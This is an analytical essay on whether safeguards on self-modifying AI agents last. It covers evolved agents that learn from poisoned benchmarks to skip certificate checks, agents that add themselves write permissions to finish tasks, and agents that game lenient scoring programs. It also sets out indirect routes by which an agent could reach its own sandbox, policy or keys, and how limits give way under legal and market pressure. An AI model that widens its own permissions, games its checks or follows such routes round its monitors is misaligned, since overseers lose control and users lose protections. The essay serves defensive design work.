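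After several generations, the researchers gave each evolved agent ten ordinary tasks involving public websites with valid certificates, and repeated each task three times. In every poisoned run, agents from SICA and Hyperagents skipped the certificate check in all 30 solutions. Agents evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate. Its standard prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and the attack worked only after the researchers rewrote that prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even then, it worked with one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and failed with two others. The attack did work on one of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the other two systems, so a model that resists it in one harness may not resist it in another.

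The researchers then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further on different benchmarks. The table gives the number of unsafe solutions out of 30 after this second stage.

| Benchmark in the second stage | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
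| A general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The flaw survived clean tasks because a program that skips the check still fetches the page from a genuine site, so there was no selection pressure against it. The general security benchmark included a relevant task, but its wording didn't mention a secure connection, and in one system the agent often solved it without using the contaminated tool. Only the benchmark built with knowledge of the flaw had much effect, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. SICA reworded the instruction to apply in fewer cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

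In SICA, a committee of three model-based reviewers also examines each proposed change. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the new instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it. The reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the wording, and the instruction stayed. In a separate run, Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer told to veto insecure changes. It approved the harmful change in the first generation, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. In the second, it required that the certificate check be kept, and the resulting agent's solutions were all safe.

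The study shows that contamination can last, but not how often this would happen in practice. The researchers followed only one contaminated agent per system, and they chose this flaw after others had worked less well in early trials. They later had partial success with two more flaws. The lost safeguard was in code that the agents wrote for other people, so a sandbox around the agents would have kept working. An agent's own limits would be at risk if it wrote the same kind of flaw into its harness.

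### Laboratory systems and deployed products

The evidence that agents can lose safeguards through selection comes from laboratory systems, in which an agent evolves over a few generations without a person approving each change. Commercial products may share some features of these systems. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code writes much of the code for its own later versions, but people review that code. A reviewer could reject a version that had lost a safeguard even if it scored well, though a hurried reviewer might not notice the loss.

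Hermes and OpenClaw are widely used, and both change their own memory and skills. However, researchers planted the 40 payloads as an experiment, so the results don't show that attackers have done the same to real users.

Copilot is a documented case of a deployed agent that could grant itself a permission. The catalogue entry shows that the product had the flaw, but not that the flaw harmed anyone. It required only ordinary permission to write files, not generations of evolution or access to the model's weights. A sensible first check for the company with the coding agent is therefore whether the agent can write to any file that its monitor or sandbox reads settings from.

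## Can a limit survive self-modification?

A limit can survive self-modification only if the agent cannot change the software that enforces the limit, the policy that software reads, the keys that authorise changes, or the path by which updates arrive, either directly or through anything it influences. Copilot did not meet this condition because the agent could write to the settings file that controlled its confirmations. That route took one step, and longer routes are harder to spot.

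One way to look for them is to draw an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever control of *x* is enough to change *y*. The condition is then:

no chain agent → *x*₁ → … → *x*ₙ ends at the enforcement software, its policy, its keys or its update path

Suppose the coding agent can edit one repository and contact one package server, and its sandbox keeps everything else read-only. This setup passes the direct test, but any of the indirect routes in this table would make it fail.

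| What must stay out of reach | Can the agent write to it directly? | A possible indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox software | No | The sandbox starts a helper program from a folder in the repository |
| Policy | No | A nightly script rebuilds the policy from a template in the repository |
| Deployment key | No | The release machine runs the repository's build script while it has the key loaded |
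| Update path | No | The sandbox downloads its updates from the package server, where the agent can publish packages |

Once the company finds a route, it can close it easily, for instance by fetching sandbox updates from a different server. Influence through people is harder to block. When a developer approves a policy change after reading the agent's explanation, the agent has influenced the developer, so no agent that talks to its owners could meet the strictest form of the condition. A workable version allows a chain of influence to pass through a person only if that person sees the exact change and doesn't rely on the agent's account of it.

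### What agents do with a writable setting

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied Dispach, software for running agents that gives each one a tool for changing its own settings. A user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the home directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file.

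The experiment used six settings that act as limits, such as who may message the agent and which network address it listens on. Some requests named the change to a setting, while others described only an outcome, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. The model gpt-5.6-luna received 36 requests of each kind, and the table shows after how many of them it had saved a change to a protected setting.

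| Protection | Request describes an outcome | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17 |
| Prompt that names the forbidden settings | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 | 19 |
| Check on every write | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt worked only against requests that used its own vocabulary. With the two combined, 4 of 36 requests still led to a change, compared with 12 without a prompt in the same run. The check on writes blocked protected changes however the user asked for them. Across two models and two versions of the check, the models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none, so the zeros in the table don't just reflect a lack of attempts. The percentages are rough because each kind of request had only six wordings.

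The check is part of the configuration tool, so an agent with a shell (a tool for running arbitrary commands) could bypass it by editing the file directly. The configuration tool lets the agent turn on a shell, which means the agent could change its own limits in two permitted steps. Hossain and Mahmud warn deployers who rely on the check not to give the agent a shell.

### A protected core

Developers can avoid this gap by enforcing limits from outside everything the agent can change. *AgentKernel* (2026) presents a design in which a separate program controls the agent's only access to models, tools and storage. The paper contrasts this with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which developers load as a library into the agent's own process. An agent that can rewrite the code of its process might also rewrite or skip the library.

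*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. A protected core, which the paper calls the kernel, holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, spending limits and version history. When the agent proposes an edit, the core checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and that the core's files are unchanged byte for byte. The core then grades the new version on two sets of tasks. It rejects the version if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times the old version's. It holds any gain of more than 0.3 for a person to review, presumably because so large a jump may come from a fault in the test.

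Only one change the system wrote for itself reached this gate. It outscored the old version on one set of tasks (0.944 to 0.927) and equalled it on the other, but the core rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much. The gate worked as designed, but a single rejection on cost is weak evidence that the core would withstand an agent trying to alter it. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for them.

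The agents raised their scores without touching the core by exploiting lenient scoring programs. They did this four times, usually within one iteration. Write protection prevents agents from changing a scoring rule, but it doesn't remove the rule's loopholes. In one task, agents had to build a program that adds numbers with as few adjustable parameters as possible. One agent turned four of its five parameters into constants, which the scorer didn't count, and claimed a total of one.

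*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit more of itself, including the procedure that proposes its edits. The evaluator, the task data and the underlying model stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing which versions to build on. The agent's code runs in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and memory, and no general internet access. Its shell can still install software from a package mirror, the same kind of permitted service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July. Zhang and colleagues present the containment as a precaution, and their experiments measure performance without testing whether an agent could get past it.

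*Hyperagents* also shows that designers may want to let agents modify more of the system. In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing which versions to build on. The agents' rules scored somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than a rule written by hand, though the differences were not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems could modify their evaluation, execution environment and eventually hardware.

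In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents evolved in containers that had no network connection and could only read the host's files. Their score on a coding benchmark rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The score does not show whether any version tried to get out of its container, and Liu and colleagues did not run a dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

None of the three projects reports an escape. A stronger test would involve telling evolved agents to alter the protected core and counting their attempts, as Hossain and Mahmud did for settings.

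### Permissions that can only narrow

A protected core also needs a rule for the permissions of new versions, tools and copies of the agent. One strict rule is that nothing the agent creates may have a permission its creator lacks. If *P* is the creator's set of permissions and *R* is the set it requests for its creation, then:

new permissions = *P* ∩ *R*

The result contains nothing outside *P*, so permissions stay within the original grant however many generations follow. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a harness where a person writes the first grant. An agent can turn a procedure it often repeats, such as counting unfinished items in a repository, into a new tool. The tool's code must declare the kinds of access it uses, and it can use only access the agent already holds. Similarly, activating a saved skill in *Agent libOS* (2026) doesn't grant the file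 or network access its tools require. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent can add restrictions on itself while it runs but can't remove rules that were in force before it started.

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved some of these properties about the code that runs. One theorem says that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and another that no agent can issue a grant to itself. The theorems cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the checks together make the system secure, and they assume that Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly. A person can also grant an agent an unsandboxed shell. The agent can then reach its own grant file with one command, and only a review step can stop it, which is nearly the same gap as in Dispach.

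Narrow permissions for each agent don't guarantee narrow permissions for all of them together. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that agents with a common parent can duplicate quotas or combine complementary permissions. Suppose the shop's refund agent has a daily cap of $500 and makes nine copies with the same cap:

10 × $500 = $5,000

No copy has a wider permission than the original, but the shop could now lose ten times as much in a day, so the copies need to share one cap. L3M does this with its budget for model calls, which a parent lends to its children instead of duplicating. The proof covers one batch of loans, and later loans and repayments would need further work.

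Restoring an old version of an agent can cause the same problem. If yesterday's version had $500 left to spend and the agent has since spent it, a careless rollback lets the agent spend another $500. Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol, which runs outside the agents, prevents this. The proof assumes that every action passes through the protocol and that the protocol's records are authentic and complete.

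Permissions that only shrink will eventually be too small for some task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that an agent's needs can grow even when the agent stays the same, for example when it finishes testing a change and has to send it to a remote server. Someone outside the agent then has to widen the grant. In L3M, a person does this by editing the grant file. A monitor could instead accept a wider policy only if it is signed with a key the agent can't use. This safeguard fails if the key's holder signs whatever the agent submits.

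A system can also withdraw an agent's permissions when the agent changes, until someone reconsiders them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that a change to any of them cancels the credentials. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) would compare a hash of the agent's definition with the approved one at the start of each task, which wouldn't detect a change made during the task. Memory is difficult for both approaches, because including it could require a new authorisation every time the agent saved a harmless note, but without it the check would miss a note that an attacker had planted.

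### Review, testing and rollback

An agent that edits its own code can remove a safeguard without changing its permissions. Developers can therefore hold each new version until it passes tests or review, and keep earlier versions to restore. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that the agent can edit during a task. A separate program, the guardian, decides whether the edited version takes effect. By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds, meaning that its source code can be turned into a working program. This check catches many edits that would stop the agent from running, but a version that has lost its security scan will usually still build.

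Exo also keeps a history that the agent can add to but not erase, and it can restore the agent's code, stored data and sandbox separately. Rollback can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad edit can persist in later versions, so if developers discover it late, they may have to discard all of those versions.

People can review every version only while versions arrive slowly. If agents produce *e* versions a day and reviewers can check *r*, with *e* greater than *r*, then:

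backlog after *t* days = (*e* − *r*) × *t*

In one experiment, the Mendel Gödel Machine made 24 new versions in about 40 hours, or about 14 a day. A reviewer who spent an hour on each could check eight in a working day, so a single run produces versions almost twice as fast as one person can review them. Ten such runs at once would produce about 144 versions a day, and the same reviewer would have a backlog of about 680 after five days ((144 − 8) × 5).

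Some edits are also harmless separately but harmful together. One might move the agent's log to a temporary folder, and another might empty that folder after each task. A reviewer who reads the edits one at a time may miss the combination. Checking every pair among *n* edits takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 276 for 24 edits. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could eventually change far faster than people can audit them.

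Automated tests help, but they also take time. The Infinity Machine needed 57 minutes and $8.22 to grade one version. Passing the tests may also be too weak a standard. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a self-modifying agent could keep behaving well while becoming harder to correct, and proposes testing whether each new version still learns from corrections. Its evidence is a small synthetic study, so it's unclear how often this happens in real agents.

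If an agent's limits are in a protected core that edits to the agent can't reach, people can leave most of those edits to automated tests and focus on the much rarer changes to the core.

### Proof before change

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a stricter standard in 2003. His Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. While one part of the machine works on its task, another searches systematically through possible proofs. The machine switches to new code *c* when it proves that:

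expected utility of switching to *c* now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

The expected utility of waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a Gödel machine won't adopt a small improvement if waiting is worth more. It applies the same test to changes to its proof search. A system that selects versions by their scores can lose a safeguard by chance, but a Gödel machine could make a harmful change only if its axioms were wrong or its utility function left out the harm.

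Under that last exception, if an agent's utility function counts finished tasks but not unauthorised deployments, the agent has sufficient reason to delete its ban on those deployments once it proves that doing so would let it finish more tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent that reasons in a formal theory *T* wants to build a successor that will act whenever it proves an action safe. The agent can't foresee every proof its successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee. If the successor reasons in theory *T*′, the agent has to prove, for every statement φ:

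if *T*′ proves φ, then φ is true

If the successor reasons as well as the agent does, which is the natural choice, then *T*′ = *T* and the agent can't establish in general that the successor reasons soundly. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, *T* proves φ whenever it proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". A theory that gave this guarantee for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so no consistent theory can give it. The agent can sometimes establish that a successor with a weaker theory reasons soundly, but each generation would then have to reason in a weaker theory than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer partial solutions but no complete one.

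The obstacle applies to blanket trust in another system's reasoning, but narrower proofs are still possible. For example, L3M's theorem that an agent can't issue itself a grant is about a fixed piece of code. It holds however well or badly the model reasons, so nobody has to prove that the model's reasoning is sound.

Neither line of work gives engineers a usable method for neural networks. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a new set of numbers makes a better or safer coding agent. The axioms would also have to describe the users, websites and other software that the agent interacts with. Zhang and colleagues call the Gödel machine approach impractical in real-world settings. The Darwin and Mendel systems named after it use test scores instead of proofs, so they lack its guarantee. The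 Löbian obstacle concerns agents that act on formal proofs, which today's language models don't do, so it doesn't rule out self-modification in these models or help anyone check it.

### When an agent would keep a limit by choice

Blocks and proofs would matter less if the agent wanted to keep its limits. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argues that an agent with goals will usually protect them from change, because it judges the change by the goals it has now. In his example, an agent that loves books would resist a modification that made it enjoy burning them, since its future self would destroy what it currently values.

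*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined this argument mathematically and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Let *u* be the agent's present utility function and *u*′ a possible replacement, and let π and π′ be the behaviour that each would produce. In simplified form, E[*u* | π′] is how good the agent expects the future to be, measured by *u*, if it behaves according to π′.

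| How the agent evaluates a change | Its comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it would have afterwards | E[*u*′ | π′] with E[*u* | π] | It adopts a utility function that is easy to satisfy |
| By its present utility function, ignoring the effect on its later behaviour | E[*u* | π] with itself | It has no reason to avoid the change |
| By its present utility function, foreseeing its later behaviour | E[*u* | π′] with E[*u* | π] | It never gains from the change, because π is already the best behaviour for *u* |

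Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for the type of agent in the last row. The result also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and that a modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

Such an agent would keep a ban on unapproved deployment if the ban were part of *u*. A ban in a settings file, outside *u*, gets no such protection. Let *A* be the set of plans open to the agent under the ban, and *B* the larger set open to it without the ban. Every plan in *A* is also in *B*, so:

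best E[*u*] over *B* ≥ best E[*u*] over *A*

Removing the ban can't worsen the best result available to the agent, and it improves that result whenever a forbidden deployment would help. Only a downside of removal itself, such as the risk that someone notices and shuts the agent down, could leave the agent worse off. An agent with stable goals may therefore have a lasting reason to remove limits that aren't part of those goals.

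Putting the limit into the agent's goals also has a drawback. If people described the limit badly, the agent would protect the bad description as firmly as a good one. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent might even make itself less responsive to corrections if being corrected reduces its expected utility.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which have no explicit utility function. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiment, the models that widened their limits in response to outcome requests were doing what the user had literally asked. An agent can remove a limit to comply with a request, without pursuing any goal of its own.

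### Agents that maintain their own enforcement software

The hardest case for the condition on write access is an agent that helps write the software that enforces its limits. This already happens on a small scale. Ganesan used Claude to help write the Infinity Machine's harness, which confines agents that are also Claude models. Nothing suggests that Claude weakened the harness. *ActPlane* allows a similar arrangement, in which another agent can write the rules but the confined agent can't change any rule loaded before it starts.

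In these arrangements, the condition can hold at every moment and still fail over time. Version 5 of the coding agent can't touch the monitor currently watching it. But if it writes part of the next monitor's source code, it can influence the limit on version 6, and the only check on that influence is whoever approves the release.

This can go wrong even when the agent has no bad intentions. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, an agent wrote the program that would score a search for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The search aimed to beat the record of 180 comparisons for sorting 31 numbers. The protected core tested the scoring program on cases with known answers, and a second agent attacked it with 23 invalid solutions, all of which the program rejected. However, the score was the wrong way round, so a valid network with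 179 comparisons would have ranked below the record. The checks had tested whether the program recognised valid networks, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task, so giving the job to a person would not have guaranteed a correct score.

A company could have a different agent review the monitor's code, but agents built on similar models may overlook the same faults. Human review is more practical for a protected core than for the agent's own edits, because the core should change less often. But the core can still contain a lot of code to read. Exo's core runtime has about 20,000 lines, while the part the agent may edit starts at about 1,000.

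Machine-checked proofs can reduce how much people have to read. An agent could write both a new monitor and a proof that it blocks unapproved deployments, and a small, trusted checker could verify the proof. Reviewers would then read the theorem and its assumptions instead of all the code. L3M works partly this way, because a change that breaks a proved property won't build. But an agent with write access to the whole codebase could, in principle, replace the theorem with a weaker one and prove that. The condition on write access would then apply to the theorem, its assumptions and the checker, so the company would have to ensure that someone other than the agent controls them and the key that signs each release.

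## Which limits last when people want them gone?

Whoever holds the key that signs a release can use it to remove a limit as well as to renew one. Keeping that key away from the agent does not protect the limit from the agent's owners, a customer who wants it removed, or a government that can order a change.

### Law, norms, markets and architecture

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig names four regulators of behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how physical or digital surroundings are built. His example is an air-conditioned house whose owner is away for the weekend. Law and norms punish an intruder afterwards, through a trespass charge or the neighbours' disapproval, while the lock stops the intruder at the door. The market also acts in advance, because people have to pay for an air conditioner before taking it home. Lessig treats software as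 a kind of architecture and argues that governments and businesses can control people's behaviour by controlling software.

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, replied that software is a distinct kind of regulator. Like a wall, it works without a person deciding each case, and it prevents an act instead of punishing it. But a wall is expensive to move, while a programmer can write almost any rule she can state precisely and change it later.

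| Regulator | When it acts | Does a person decide each case? | Is it easy to rewrite in detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Usually after a breach | Yes | Fairly easy |
| Physical architecture | Before | No | No |
| Software | Before | No | Yes |

Grimmelmann adds that software fails more suddenly than other regulators. A law that officials have stopped taking seriously tends to weaken case by case, but changing a single bit can break a working program completely. Since no person reviews the program's decisions, nobody may notice at first.

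Programmers can rewrite software, but users can't easily undo the programmers' choices. With the coding agent's network block, the administrator is in the programmer's position. The block can therefore be trivial for the administrator to remove but fixed for the agent and for a developer without administrator rights.

### From a heavy key to a key card

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that social rules last largely because of physical objects. In *Technology Is Society Made Durable* (1991), he describes a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk when they go out. A few guests do so when asked politely, and a few more when they see a written notice. The manager then attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand it in because they don't want to carry it, even if they have forgotten the request or don't care about it.

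The weight on a hotel key is not strictly a technically enforced limit, since a guest with a large bag can still walk out with the key. Many hotels now use plastic cards that stop working at check-out. This limit is harder for guests to get around, because an expired card opens nothing, but easier for staff to lift. A receptionist can extend a card in seconds, whereas taking the weights off 200 keys would take someone an afternoon, and guests would notice.

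An administrator's setting resembles the card. Latour's argument applies to the people and agents who have to live with the setting, but it is much weaker for the person who controls it. Removing the weights from hotel keys takes effort, and other people can see it happen. Changing a software setting is easy and invisible to others unless somebody designs it otherwise.

### A customer who wanted all lawful uses

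In 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI removed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that the ban was a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically. Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

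In autumn 2025, the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic believed that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

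The department said no vendor should have a veto over its decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds.

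The contract made the two restrictions somewhat durable, because the department couldn't remove them on its own and spent months trying to negotiate them away. But the department could still drop the supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The protection therefore depended partly on the market, Lessig's third regulator, because a vendor's restriction is less effective when a competitor will sell the same thing without it.

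### OpenAI's safeguards in the cloud

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI argued that its restrictions were more enforceable than Anthropic's because the models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. It would not put models on edge devices, such as a computer inside a drone, because it considers edge deployment necessary for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies.

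The court's findings about Claude Gov partly support this comparison. A company that runs the safeguards itself has at least a chance of detecting and stopping a forbidden use, and Anthropic had no such chance. But OpenAI's classifiers are probabilistic, and the contract permits "all lawful purposes", which is hard to express as a rule about prompts. A request to analyse phone locations may be lawful with a warrant and unlawful without one, and the request may not show whether there is a warrant.

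The cloud-only rule is a firmer limit, but it restricts only where the model runs, not what people do with its output. thezvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic thought the rule made no difference, because any model used for weapons would run in the cloud anyway. The Information claimed to have obtained an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

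Critics also found gaps in the wording. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions contradicted this reading. Some observers also doubted that OpenAI's software would be allowed to refuse a lawful request.

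OpenAI and the department amended the contract within days. On 2 March, OpenAI published new language that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom thezvi quotes, thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but he also described how a hostile government lawyer might evade it. In US intelligence law, "surveillance" has a technical meaning that covers intercepting communications, so analysing purchased location records might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuous activity, so a single search for people who visited a particular mosque might not count either.

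OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, which makes them hard for the department to remove but easy for OpenAI. The company could loosen a classifier without amending the contract, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out because the work is classified.

### Two courts and two kinds of limit

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, under two statutes. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court also rejected the designation under the narrower statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The department had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, a deployed model does not change, and the department and its cloud suppliers test any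 replacement before using it. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority said Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for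 threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

Anthropic's inability to control a deployed model helped its case in California, but its ability to build restrictions into the model hurt its case in Washington. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, a supplier that makes its limits harder for the government to remove also gives the government a stronger legal reason to exclude it. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to any developer that can push software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The department agreed to OpenAI's safeguards, even though they seem to fit that description at least as well as Claude's training does.

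The ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

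Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had still reportedly passed $900 billion. A smaller supplier might have had to give up the restrictions to survive.

### Written rules that gave way

In the same month that Anthropic refused the department's terms, it dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, since 2023. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could drop the pledge alone because it was company policy, whereas changing the contractual ban on surveillance required both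 parties to agree.

The European Union also postponed rules it had already passed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the change about eight months earlier, in November 2025.

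The table compares these changes with an administrator turning off the coding agent's network block.

| Change | Time taken | Who had to agree | What outsiders could see | How they could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk duties | About eight months from the proposal | The European Parliament and member states | The proposal and the final law | Lobbying, elections, courts |
| Anthropic drops its pledge | Not known outside the company | Anthropic | The new policy | Public criticism |
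| OpenAI and the department amend their contract | Three days after the agreement | Both parties | Published extracts | Public criticism |
| An administrator turns off the network block | Seconds | The administrator | Nothing, unless someone shares the log | Only through the company |

A public process doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. The slowest and most public of these processes still ended with a weaker rule, and the EU's duties were relaxed before they applied. But a public process gives people who rely on a rule time to oppose a change or prepare for it, whereas a developer who assumes the network block is on gets no warning if it is off.

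The federal ban on Claude took effect at very different speeds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the government's personnel office blocked access immediately, while the department allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. An office can block a website with one setting, but replacing a model that other systems depend on takes months. Anthropic's legal challenge won a first ruling in California on 26 March, four weeks after the ban, when the personnel office had already blocked access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

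A limit could also last longer if other things depend on it. If nothing else relies on the coding agent's network block, turning it off causes no immediate problems. If the release system rejects code written while the block was off, and a customer's contract requires a daily record that it was on, the administrator can still turn it off but will soon have to explain why.

### Adding friction to a setting

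A company can also make a setting slower to change by dividing the authority to change it. Suppose three people hold keys, and each would independently give in to pressure to loosen a limit with a probability of 30 per cent. The chance that the limit falls depends on how many keys the change needs:

any one key: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

any two keys: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22 per cent

all three keys: 0.3³ ≈ 3 per cent

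Adding key holders without requiring more signatures makes the limit weaker, because anyone who wants it removed has more people they can try to persuade. The figures also depend on the key holders deciding independently, which is unlikely if all three report to the same manager. Giving one key to a customer or an outside auditor would probably help more than adding another employee.

Requiring every key also means that one person on holiday could hold up an urgent repair. A company could reduce this problem by letting any key holder tighten a limit at once, while requiring several signatures and a week's notice to loosen one. This wouldn't help when an urgent repair requires a looser limit, so the company would still need an emergency procedure, and people under pressure would be tempted to use it.

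### Copy protection

Copy protection is an older case in which the person who wanted the limit gone owned the machine that enforced it. From the 1980s, users routinely broke publishers' software locks, and publishers then sought legal protection. A 1996 treaty required its members to provide remedies against breaking such locks, and the US Congress did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

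The film studios soon needed that law. They had scrambled the contents of DVDs so that only licensed players could read them, but in 1999 programmers released DeCSS, which unscrambled the discs. Millions of existing players depended on the scrambling method, so the studios couldn't simply change it, which made the limit harder to repair. In 2000, a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing the program.

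Copies of DeCSS stayed online, so the law did not restore the lock. But it made selling a product that broke the lock risky for established companies, which kept such tools out of most shops. The lock itself deterred casual copying without anyone having to bring a case. Grimmelmann was nevertheless sceptical of using software to restrict digital media, partly because software can fail suddenly. He also pointed out that people can't ignore a rule in software, whereas they can often ignore a legal rule that nobody cares enough to invoke.

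The statute also lets people seek exemptions from the ban, which the Librarian of Congress considers every three years. In 2010, he allowed owners to modify their phones to run unapproved apps. Other locks disappeared because the companies that imposed them came to prefer selling without them. By 2009, Apple and the major record labels had agreed to sell songs without copy protection, even though breaking such protection was still illegal.

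A similar law for agents could forbid companies to turn off a required sandbox. It would restrain the owner, whom the sandbox itself is least able to stop. Location checks in AI chips would need the same legal support, because the chip's owner may want to defeat them. Legislators would have to exempt security researchers, who can't test a sandbox properly without trying to break it.

### Limits that escape challenge

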